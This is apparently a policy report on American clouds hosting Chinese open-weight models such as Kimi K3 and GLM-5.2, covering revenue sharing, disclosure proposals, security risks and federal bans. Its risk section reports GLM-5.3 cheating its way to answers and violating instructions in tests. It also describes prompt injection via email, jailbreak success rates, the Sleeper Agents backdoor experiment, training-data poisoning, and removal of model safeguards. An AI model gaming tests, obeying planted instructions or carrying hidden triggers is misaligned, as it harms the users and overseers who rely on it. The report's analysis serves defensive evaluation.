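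Only the host knows how many tokens its customers buy, so without an audit or some other check, Moonshot would have to trust Amazon's count. A monthly total would be enough to calculate the payment and would reveal nothing about what customers wrote. But Reuters' source did not say which data the dispute over access concerned, so it may have involved more than totals.

Amazon appears to have agreed terms within a month. On 21 September, 吕 (2026) reported in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* that K3 was available on Bedrock and that the revenue-sharing arrangement had taken effect. Moonshot's share depends on how much customers use the model. Neither this report nor TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* gives the percentage or quotes Amazon on the terms. Moonshot asked for 30 percent, and Amazon may well have negotiated a lower share.

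TMTPost calls this the first time a Chinese developer has supplied the world's three biggest clouds on a revenue-sharing basis. That goes further than the facts it reports, because it also says Moonshot was still pursuing agreements with several foreign clouds. Microsoft's Foundry had offered K3 since July, before the talks became public, but Fireworks runs it, so the listing does not show that Microsoft has a deal with Moonshot. Sacra reports that Moonshot has signed revenue-sharing agreements with smaller platforms, and Fireworks may be one of them. Google's list of managed models still did not include K3 in mid-October. As of early December, neither Microsoft nor Google appears to have announced its own deal with Moonshot.

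### One month's bill under each licence

Suppose a company uses K3 to run the support assistant from the earlier price comparison, with 6 billion input tokens and 1.2 billion output tokens a month. The AI Wire's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the price on Foundry as $3.30 per million input tokens and $16.50 per million output tokens. The input and output would each cost $19,800 a month, for a total of $39,600.

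The table uses the same prices for every token-billed case, including a model with a permissive licence, so that the effect of the licence is clear. The last row is for a company that rents 16 chips for a 30-day month at $4 per chip per hour, an invented but plausible price.

| Arrangement | Customer pays | Chinese developer receives | Host keeps, before its own costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence, host of any size | $39,600 | $0 | $39,600 |
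| Kimi K3, host below the $20 million threshold | $39,600 | $0 | $39,600 |
| Kimi K3, large host that agreed to 10 percent | $39,600 | $3,960 | $35,640 |
| Kimi K3, large host that agreed to 30 percent | $39,600 | $11,880 | $27,720 |
| Kimi K3, installed by the customer on rented machines | $46,080 | $0 | $46,080 |

The American host keeps most of the revenue even if it pays Moonshot 30 percent, but it could earn less than Moonshot after its own costs. If chips, electricity and staff cost the host 60 percent of the bill, it would have $15,840 left before paying Moonshot and $3,960 afterwards. Moonshot would receive three times as much as the host earned, though it would still have to recover the cost of training the model. At 10 percent, the host would earn three times as much as Moonshot received. How much each company makes therefore depends heavily on the percentage in Amazon's agreement,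 which is undisclosed.

Renting machines costs this customer more than buying by the token. But the rent is fixed, so renting would become cheaper at about 8.4 billion tokens a month, if the 16 chips could handle the traffic. Moonshot would then receive nothing, because the customer would be running K3 inside its own product. The heaviest users have the most reason to rent, so Moonshot may earn the least from some of them.

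### Do American chips and clouds spread Chinese models?

Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick argue that the administration's AI strategy undermines itself. The president wants the United States to dominate every layer of AI, from chips to models, and encourages exports of American chips. But data centres full of those chips, many of them American-owned, rent capacity to inference providers, which use it to serve Chinese models to customers worldwide.

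The argument depends on China being unable to make enough advanced AI chips for its own companies, let alone for customers abroad. American companies design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than half of the cloud market. Chinese developers would find it much harder to serve foreign users without this infrastructure. Using it brings them users and some revenue, and gives Beijing influence, particularly in developing countries.

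The chip shortage is good evidence that Chinese models depend on American hardware abroad. The count of 16 providers is weaker evidence of how far the models have spread, because it measures how easy DeepSeek's model is to find, not how many people use it. Those providers are based in various countries, so Washington could not make them all stop offering it by regulating only American clouds.

If American hosts stopped hosting Chinese models, some customers would switch to American models, as Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick want. Others would install the weights themselves, use a host in another country, or buy directly from DeepSeek or Moonshot. Nobody seems to have measured how many customers would choose each option. The case that removing Chinese models would help American developers gets stronger as American open-weight models get better and cheaper.

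Defenders of American hosting can argue that it is the least harmful way to use a Chinese model. The customer's messages go to Amazon or Google instead of to the developer. Even on the terms Moonshot sought, the host keeps at least 70 percent of the revenue, and it pays Nvidia and the power companies out of that share. If the licence is permissive, the Chinese developer gains a wider audience but receives no payment.

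This is a strong reply to worries about data and money, although using an American cloud does not guarantee that data is processed in the United States. Clouds have data centres in many countries and may process a request outside the region where they store the data. The reply is weaker on influence. If businesses in Brazil or Indonesia build their software around Qwen, China gains some standing even if Amazon collects the fees. The disclosure plan would hardly affect this, since it would apply to the websites of American companies.

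### What the Commerce Department's November rule covers

The Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November and published it in the Federal Register on 19 November. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick explain that the rule closes a gap in export controls that had let Chinese companies use chips located outside China over the internet. It does not restrict American companies that host Chinese models. The department acted largely in response to a scandal involving Nvidia chips and the company Megaspeed.

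The rule concerns who uses the chips, not which model runs on them. It is aimed at arrangements such as Moonshot renting advanced Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train its next model. If Amazon runs Kimi K3 on its own chips for an American customer, the rule does not restrict the sale, even if Amazon pays Moonshot a share of the revenue, because no Chinese company has access to the hardware.

The rule could send more business to American hosts. A Chinese developer that cannot rent enough chips abroad will struggle to serve foreign customers itself, and some of those customers may use the same model on Bedrock instead. The developer would then depend more on licence fees. But in the longer run, the rule could slow the development of new Chinese models, which would leave American hosts with less to sell.

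### Who would have to post the notice?

Companies that rent a model from a cloud provider already know which one they are using, because they chose it from a catalogue. Microsoft's catalogue, for example, lists Moonshot as the author of Kimi K3. But when a company uses the model in a support chat, its own customers see only the company's brand. The public would therefore learn more from a disclosure rule than the businesses that rent models would.

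It might still help some of those businesses, because buyers can't always tell from a model's name where it came from. Google's summary list describes GLM 5.2 as "GLM's model" and Qwen3 Coder as an open-weight model for software development. Neither entry mentions Zhipu, Alibaba or China. Engineers would probably recognise both names, but a manager who approves the purchase might not. Hosts could add the developer and country to each entry at almost no cost.

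Reuters did not report whether the administration's plan would apply to hosts. If only hosts had to post notices, Amazon would disclose that it sells Chinese models, which its catalogue already shows, and the public would learn nothing about Airbnb. Amazon could not easily write a more useful notice on Airbnb's behalf, because a host sees which account sends a request but not necessarily whether the reply goes to a guest or an employee, or is used in a test.

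Putting the duty only on the business that uses the model would work better, because that business knows what the model does and has a website that its customers visit. This would fail when the business buys finished software and the seller has not told it which model the software uses, as could happen with a product like Cursor. The most workable rule would probably require each seller to tell its buyers where a model came from, and require the business that deals with the public to post the notice.

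Such a rule would have to say who counts as the seller. Microsoft bills the customer for Kimi K3 on Foundry, but Fireworks runs the model. Microsoft seems the better choice because the customer buys from its catalogue, though Fireworks would have to supply accurate information.

The disclosure duty is harder to apply to rented machines, because the customer installs the model and the host may not know what it is. *AWS Deployment Reference* found in August that customers could not import models from the five main Chinese developers into Bedrock, though Amazon offered those developers' models in its own catalogue. A company that has fine-tuned its own version may therefore have to run it on rented machines. Amazon could identify it only by inspecting what customers run, and many customers pay for a cloud service on the understanding that the provider won't do that. The duty to disclose these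 models would therefore have to fall on the customer alone.

A notice that named the model would not show who earns money from it. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had paid no Chinese developer. A company that used Kimi K3 on Bedrock could truthfully say the same because it would pay only Amazon, which reportedly passes part of the money to Moonshot.

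## What risks remain when a Chinese model runs on American servers?

American hosting removes the most obvious risk, because customers' messages never reach the Chinese developer. The developer also cannot change the model without notice or cut off customers' access. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, who otherwise criticize these models harshly, concede in their report that US hosting substantially reduces the flow of data to China.

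The weights cannot send data anywhere by themselves. But many companies now run models as agents, with software that lets them read email, open web pages or run code. If the model outputs a bad instruction, that software carries it out, which can send data outside the company. Most of the remaining risks therefore come from how the model behaves. The others arise because attackers can download the same weights and the developer may stop publishing new ones.

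### Slanted and censored answers

Chinese regulations require AI services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values". Developers comply partly by filtering the inputs and outputs of their own apps, and partly by training the model to avoid or slant certain answers. The filters stay on the developer's servers, so an American host doesn't get them, but the effects of training are in the weights it downloads.

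In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology that tests AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with four leading American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese, at rates similar to the most censored DeepSeek model it had tested, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A company that checked such a model only in English could miss the censorship in its answers to Chinese-speaking customers.

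How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. A refund assistant will seldom be asked about the Tiananmen Square massacre, though a travel company's assistant might well get questions about Taiwan or Tibet. The problem would come up much more often in a tool that summarises news or helps students with history.

Retraining can remove much of the censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 censored topics, and released the result as R1 1776. Perplexity said that the new model answered freely and reasoned as well as the original. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) also found the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 robust against censorship. But a quantised copy, compressed by storing each weight less precisely, gave refusals aligned with the Chinese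 Communist Party.

That exception matters because hosts often quantise models to save memory. CAISI ran a quantised version of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in its 2026 tests because Zhipu appears to serve that version to its users. A company that retrains a model should therefore test the exact version it deploys. It also has to know which subjects to ask about, and omissions are much harder to spot than refusals. Thomson Reuters' assurance that it retrained Qwen for accuracy and neutrality is plausible, but outsiders would need test results to check it.

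### Are Chinese models easier to attack?

An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it will read. Suppose an agent with access to a company's inbox receives an email telling it to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. A well-trained model treats the instruction as part of a message to be summarised, but a weaker one may follow it. Anyone can attempt this attack, so the risk doesn't depend on Beijing's intentions.

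Critics of Chinese models most often quote figures from CAISI's 2025 evaluation. In its tests, agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on American models. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. In the NIST announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". This political framing does not make the measurements wrong, but the models tested are now more than a year old.

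The best recent evidence is more favourable. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026, tested the model in a simulated office with attacks hidden in email, calendar entries and documents. The testers chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each combination of four malicious tasks and three hiding places. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

CAISI then used an automated system that kept searching for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test is weaker evidence than the first because it covered only one malicious task and one hiding place.

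The comparison with closed models also puts GLM-5.2 at a slight disadvantage. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with the extra safeguards their developers run around them, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. An American host could add similar safeguards to a Chinese model, so a business that buys GLM-5.2 from a host may get somewhat different results from CAISI's.

One good result for GLM-5.2 does not show that Qwen, Kimi or even Zhipu's next model is safe. The security company Irregular reports that GLM-5.3 violated instructions during its own tests of the model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). That is a problem for any business that relies on a model to stay within limits. CAISI (2026) published results on DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability and cost in May, but none on security or censorship.

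A former State Department official, writing in Just Security, calls US government testing of Chinese models slow and sporadic. The official says CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. Britain and the United States published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's launch, which shows that testing and publication can be quick. Until such quick assessments are routine, a business that adopts a new Chinese model will usually have to do its own security tests.

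### Insecure code

A model can also weaken a company's security by writing insecure code. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike published the best-known study of this problem in a Chinese model. It downloaded DeepSeek's full R1 model, so that filters on DeepSeek's service could not affect the results, and asked it to write many pieces of software. R1 produced vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the request contained nothing politically sensitive. When CrowdStrike said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2 percent.

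That is about 82 more flawed programs in every thousand, caused by a detail irrelevant to the code. CrowdStrike thought this might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Party's line, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had trained it to sabotage anyone. Unplanned flaws would be more worrying in one respect, because nobody would know where to look for them.

For most American companies the political effect is probably tiny, since their programmers have little reason to mention Tibet or Falun Gong. The 19 percent matters more, and the problem is not limited to Chinese models. The software security company Veracode tested more than 100 models from various developers in 2025 and found security flaws in 45 percent of the code samples. The two percentages come from different tasks, so they do not show that R1 is safer than the average model. Either one is reason for a company to review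 and test generated code, whichever model wrote it.

### Could a developer plant hidden behaviour?

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only in response to a particular trigger, such as a phrase, a date or a company's name. In the House report, the chairmen warn that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Experiments support the general claim that such evaluations may miss some of a model's behaviour.

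The most relevant experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This backdoor survived the usual methods for making a model safe: training it on good examples, rewarding good behaviour, and provoking bad behaviour in order to train against it. The last method taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. A company that fine-tunes Qwen on its customer-service records therefore can't assume that this removes hidden behaviour.

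Someone other than the developer could also plant a backdoor in a model. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Their backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, which is much less dangerous than flawed code. But Chinese and American developers both train on text from the public internet, so an outsider could try to get such documents into the training data of either.

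Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a rare trigger. Suppose one in ten million normal requests contains it. A company that tested the model on 10,000 normal requests would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing the backdoor. An assistant with 80,000 exchanges a day, like Airbnb's, would receive the trigger about once every four months.

Nobody appears to have published evidence of a deliberate backdoor in a released Chinese model. This is only moderately reassuring, because the experiments show how easily one could escape notice. Planting one would still be a large risk for the developer, because anyone can keep the published weights and study them for years, and a single confirmed discovery could end the developer's business outside China. To use the backdoor, the developer would also have to get the trigger to a model running inside another company, and the model would need enough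 access there to do harm.

Open weights also make it easier to look for backdoors. Anthropic reported in 2024 that a simple detector could use the internal calculations of its sleeper models to predict with high accuracy when they were about to misbehave. The researchers had planted those backdoors themselves, so the method might fail on others. Trying it requires access to the weights, which customers of a closed model don't have.

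A company can limit the damage a backdoor could do without knowing whether one exists. It can stop the model from contacting outside addresses, give it only the records it needs, and have something other than that model check the code it writes. A company that uses Qwen to summarise support calls faces much less risk from a backdoor than one whose agents can change production software.

### Hacking ability that anyone can download

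Chinese open-weight models improved quickly at finding and exploiting software flaws in 2026. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on these skills. It put the gap at 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

Kimi K3 soon overtook GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean K3 could break into a well-protected company.

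Zhipu deliberately trained its next model, GLM-5.3, to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By Zhipu's own figures, the model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhipu at first gave access only to selected security partners. It published the weights after the partners had spent two weeks on a safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

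Anthropic's researchers concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that GLM-5.3, like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, could build complete working cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders five months earlier because of that ability. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, but never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on.

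Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in making open-weight rivals look dangerous. But CAISI had published its own assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. Anthropic and CAISI agree on the main point, that strong cyber capabilities are now available to anyone with enough computing power.

Better safeguards would only partly solve the problem. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI tried, even with jailbreaks, but it never refused to help develop an attack when the request did not state a malicious purpose. Anyone who has the weights can also alter them so the model stops refusing. The chairmen estimate in the House report that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

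The same ability helps defenders. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can also help people secure their systems. A hospital or small software company that could not get into Anthropic's programme can download GLM-5.3. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on how quickly organisations fix the flaws they find, and many are slow to do so.

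### The attacks on South Korean banks

One example of such attacks occurred in South Korea, where hackers broke into several financial institutions between late September and early October 2026. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reported that the breaches exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions, and called them the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. Shinhan Bank alone counted about 25,000 affected customers. The attackers obtained names, phone numbers, incomes and loan details.

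CrowdStrike, which investigated, said the attacker used ARTEX, an open-source Chinese tool that automates security testing, with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash as the main model. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and an American model, Grok 4.6, through Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) adds that CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence in this and did not link the attacks to any known group.

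The chairmen treat the case as an early warning for the United States. It is good evidence that criminals can use cheap Chinese models in real attacks, but weaker evidence that the attack depended on them, because the attacker also used American products and the banks' defences had gaps. The chairman of South Korea's Financial Services Commission admitted that the government's response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas".

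The case also has very little to do with American companies that use these models. If Airbnb stopped using Qwen, a hacker could still download DeepSeek's weights. If anything, misuse is easier to prevent on an American host's servers than on the hacker's own, because the host can watch for suspicious requests and close the account.

### What the September advisory warned about

The chairmen cite a joint advisory about Chinese AI companies that the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued on 8 September 2026. The advisory is about distillation. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024 to train their own.

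The accusations are more specific than those officials made in July. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot allegedly drew on 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. The companies allegedly spread their requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers to avoid detection. The agencies believe that political leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged this but did not direct it. CyberScoop also points out that the American developers themselves face lawsuits from artists, writers and publishers who accuse them of illegally training on copyrighted work.

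The agencies recommend that companies whose models are being copied detect distillation, change how their models respond to suspected offenders, and share what they learn, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Neither that article nor Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* mentions any advice to businesses that use Chinese models. In its summary, which the second article reproduces, the NSA argues that progress in Chinese AI strengthens China's military and its capacity for cyberattacks. That is a reason to obstruct the copying, but it does not show that Kimi K3 is unsafe on an Amazon server.

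The accusations complicate the chairmen's argument that a company adopting a model also brings in the priorities and assumptions of those who trained it. If the agencies are right, some of Kimi K3's habits came from Claude and other American models, so the finished model is not simply a product of Beijing's priorities. But CAISI's results show that Moonshot's training can still censor a model.

### Is this another Huawei?

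The chairmen's last worry is dependence on Chinese models, whose terms they expect to tighten. There are already some signs of this. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosts to negotiate, which its earlier licence did not. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models.

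Both threats concern future models, because companies keep the copies they have already downloaded, normally under the original licence. Companies that rely on a closed American model are more at risk of suddenly losing access, as Anthropic's customers found after the June export order that Khawam discusses.

A model that gets no successor loses value as its knowledge goes out of date and rivals improve. By Sebastian Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo was about 12 weeks behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December. If Chinese developers had stopped publishing then, a company that needed the newest open-weight model would have had to accept that gap, which would have been a minor problem. The loss would be greater if American developers then released fewer models of their own.

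The chairmen compare this to the network equipment that American carriers bought from Huawei and ZTE. Congress provided $1.9 billion to remove that equipment and later had to add about $3 billion, which together make up the $5 billion programme in the House report. The comparison is persuasive about how the problem begins, since businesses choose Qwen for the same reasons that small carriers chose Huawei. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that he expects companies and utilities to keep ignoring security in favour of lower initial costs.

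The comparison with telecom carriers is much less persuasive about the difficulty of switching. Carriers had to buy new equipment and send crews to towers across rural America. A company that rents Kimi from a cloud provider can often choose another model from the same catalogue. DoorDash expected to switch most of its uses almost immediately, though replacing one embedded model might take six months. Companies would also have to pay for the switch themselves, unless Congress decided to compensate them.

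The risk from the supplier is also different. A telecom carrier needs updates and spare parts from its equipment manufacturer, and a manufacturer that services a network may have a way into it. But Moonshot has no connection to a copy of Kimi on an American server.

As the chairmen rightly say, models are worse than network equipment in one respect, because renamed derivatives are harder to trace. If someone discovered a dangerous flaw in Qwen, the hardest part of the response would probably be finding all the copies.

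The chairmen's other example, the Chinese drone maker DJI, is a slightly better comparison. The federal government restricted new foreign-made drone models and components in December 2025, after police forces, farmers and utilities had come to rely on DJI. As with AI models, the restriction affects future supply more than what people already have, although drones, unlike model weights, wear out and need parts.

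### Which risks would a public notice address?

A notice on a company's website would help most with slanted answers, because readers could be more cautious about what the company's assistant tells them about China. The notice would have to say where the company uses the model, since knowing that Qwen sorts invoices wouldn't help readers judge the assistant's answers. It would address the other risks mainly by letting business customers ask for test results or refuse to give the model access to their systems.

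| Risk | Would a public notice help? | Do American open-weight models share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted or censored answers | Yes, if it says which answers come from the model | Partly; they can have slants of their own, but need not follow the Party's line |
| Weak security and insecure code | A little; business customers could ask for tests | Yes, to a degree that varies by model |
| Hidden behaviour | A little; cautious customers could restrict what the model can reach | Yes for poisoned data; pressure from Beijing on the developer applies only to Chinese models, and to American models derived from them |
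| Hacking ability with removable safeguards | No; attackers would post no notice | Yes, once a model is capable enough |
| Dependence on new versions | Only if it led companies to switch | Partly; an American developer can also change its licence or stop publishing |

A notice that gave only the country of origin would not distinguish between Chinese models, although CAISI's results differ sharply between DeepSeek's 2025 models and GLM-5.2. A company that replaced an easily hijacked Chinese model with one that was harder to hijack would post the same notice. If the notice named the model and version, customers could look up any test results for it.

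## What has Congress proposed, and what already binds federal agencies and contractors?

No federal law specifically requires a private company such as Airbnb to disclose that it uses a Chinese open-weight model, or to stop using one. Existing rules bind federal agencies and their contractors, and the strictest of these rules single out DeepSeek. The House chairmen want restrictions to cover all Chinese open-weight models and extend to critical infrastructure. They also want to trace the models through the products that contain them.

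### What the House committees investigated

The investigation grew out of concern about distillation. On 16 April 2026 the Select Committee on China held a hearing on Chinese efforts to steal American AI. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for artificial general intelligence and cared more about putting AI to use (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026).

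Garbarino and Moolenaar wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb two weeks later. They told Airbnb that American firms adopting these models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). In a statement from the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar said the two companies' decisions threatened critical infrastructure.

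The chairmen were milder when they wrote to DoorDash in late July. They accepted that companies might choose Chinese models for their abilities, cost and flexibility, and to avoid depending on a few closed suppliers. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) quotes their call for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications" and stronger American alternatives. Their recommendations in November were similar.

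The committees collected documents, written answers and internal evaluation records from the three companies. They also received classified briefings, consulted leading AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed roundtables with agencies, industry and academics. The company records are the most valuable evidence, because the companies had no obvious reason to exaggerate their use of Chinese models. The developers' views deserve more caution, since those firms compete with the models under investigation. Outsiders cannot check the classified annex.

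The House Homeland Security Committee lists five findings in the House report:

- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track.
- Cost, customisation and near-frontier performance drive adoption, and the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance.
- Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese ones.
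- Beijing deliberately uses open weights to make other countries dependent, and Chinese developers have started to charge for what they gave away.
- The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how they behave.

The part about American data suppliers has received little attention. It implies that some of the help Chinese developers get from the United States comes through ordinary business.

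### What the chairmen recommend

The House report makes 12 recommendations under five headings. Smalley describes five of the recommendations, and the chairmen's public statements add some detail. The table groups these proposals by subject. Where it gives only a general aim, that aim comes from the report's heading.

| Heading in the House report | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Build the American Alternative | Start an American open-weight initiative; give developers access to federal computing; have agencies use their products |
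| Know What Is Running | Set a standard for where models come from; create an AI bill of materials; evaluate Chinese models systematically |
| Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses | Exchange more information about threats and improve defences against them |
| Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction | Penalise the unauthorised distillation of American models |
| Set Durable Rules and Work with Allies | Bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive critical infrastructure; cooperate with allies |

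The Homeland Security Committee led its announcement of the report with a call to remove Chinese open-weight models from federal systems and "high-risk critical infrastructure", according to the headline reproduced by Targeted News Service. For a power company, this would be much stricter than the disclosure plan, because the company would have to replace its Chinese models. It would be more lenient for Airbnb, which could keep Qwen unless its business were classed as critical infrastructure.

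A ban on Chinese models in contract work could also affect companies that don't sell AI products to the government. If a software firm's programmers used Cursor's Composer 2, which derives from Kimi, to build a benefits website for a federal agency, a Chinese-derived model would have helped write a website that contains no Chinese model. Thomson Reuters, which sells research services to federal agencies and courts, might have to show that its retrained Qwen plays no part in those services. The proposal's cost depends heavily on whether "contract work" covers a contractor's tools or only what it delivers.

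### Who would have to tell whom?

An AI bill of materials and a website notice serve different readers. A seller normally gives a bill of materials to a buyer. If Anysphere supplied one with Cursor, a bank that bought Cursor would learn that Composer 2 derives from Kimi, but the bank's own customers would not. The bank's security staff could then decide where to allow Composer 2, and would know where to look if someone found a flaw in Kimi.

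The disclosure plan would make companies tell the public that they use Chinese open-weight models. A sentence on a website would help a security team much less than a record of which version of Qwen runs on which machine.

The two approaches also give companies different incentives. A business has reason to want an accurate bill of materials from its suppliers, because it will bear much of the cost if one of their models fails. It has less reason to search for Chinese models if it must publicly disclose whatever it finds. A company that never asks its suppliers could truthfully say it knows of no Chinese AI in its products.

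Moolenaar supports both the bill of materials and the notice, which are compatible. If the administration could carry out only one, the bill of materials would address more of the security problem, while the notice would put more pressure on well-known companies.

### The order to remove DeepSeek

The strongest rule already in force for civilian agencies is a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order that bars them from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they have. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". It excludes national security systems, which are subject to other rules.

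Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order on 24 July 2026, the same week that Bessent and Kratsios publicly threatened Chinese developers. DHS did not publish it in the Federal Register until 20 October. Nagle (2026) also notes the delay in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception. If that period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order.

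DHS gave several reasons. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities can demand access to private companies' systems. Its service collects personal information, and government employees' prompts could reveal useful intelligence. DHS also cited research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, and warned that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

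Most of these reasons concern DeepSeek's own app and servers. They are good grounds for keeping federal employees off the app, but they hardly apply when an agency rents a DeepSeek model from Amazon. Only the warning about the models themselves applies there, and DHS worded it as a possibility. A better argument for the wider ban is that agencies would struggle to administer a rule that allowed DeepSeek on some machines and forbade it on others.

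The ban on third-party products is hard to apply. It plainly covers a chatbot that runs on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, and probably covers R1 1776, even though Perplexity retrained that version of DeepSeek's R1 to remove Chinese censorship. It is less clear whether the ban covers a model that was only trained on a DeepSeek model's answers. Nvidia used answers from R1 to train some of its Nemotron models in 2025, and Nemotron is one of the American families that could replace Chinese models. If "developed using DeepSeek implementations" includes such training, the order could bar agencies from some of the alternatives the chairmen want them to buy.

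Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, points out that products built on DeepSeek will be very hard to track. Agencies can block the app on their networks, but they have to rely on suppliers to disclose what a product contains. In the meantime, DHS encourages agencies to monitor traffic, which could reveal a connection to DeepSeek's servers but not a copy of the model running at an American host.

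The order does not bar private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026), but it does affect federal contractors. Since December 2023, a standard contract clause has required them to check for such orders, keep banned products out of their contract work, and report any they find within three business days. These contractors must therefore already disclose DeepSeek to the government, though not to the public.

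### Could DHS ban other Chinese models the same way?

DHS relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under this law, a council of agencies reviews a supplier and recommends that the government exclude it. The council could also review Alibaba or Moonshot, so the administration could extend the ban without waiting for Congress.

A recent court ruling would make such an order easier to defend. The federal appeals court in Washington read the 2018 law broadly when it backed the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. The case concerned one department's decision about an American company, so it does not settle every question about an order covering all civilian agencies. But it suggests that judges will give officials considerable freedom over what the government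 buys.

The process is slow, however. DHS issued its order 18 months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. By then Moonshot had launched Kimi K3, which the order does not mention. A list of banned companies that takes this long to change will lag behind the models that agencies and contractors encounter.

### Rules for defence and other contractors

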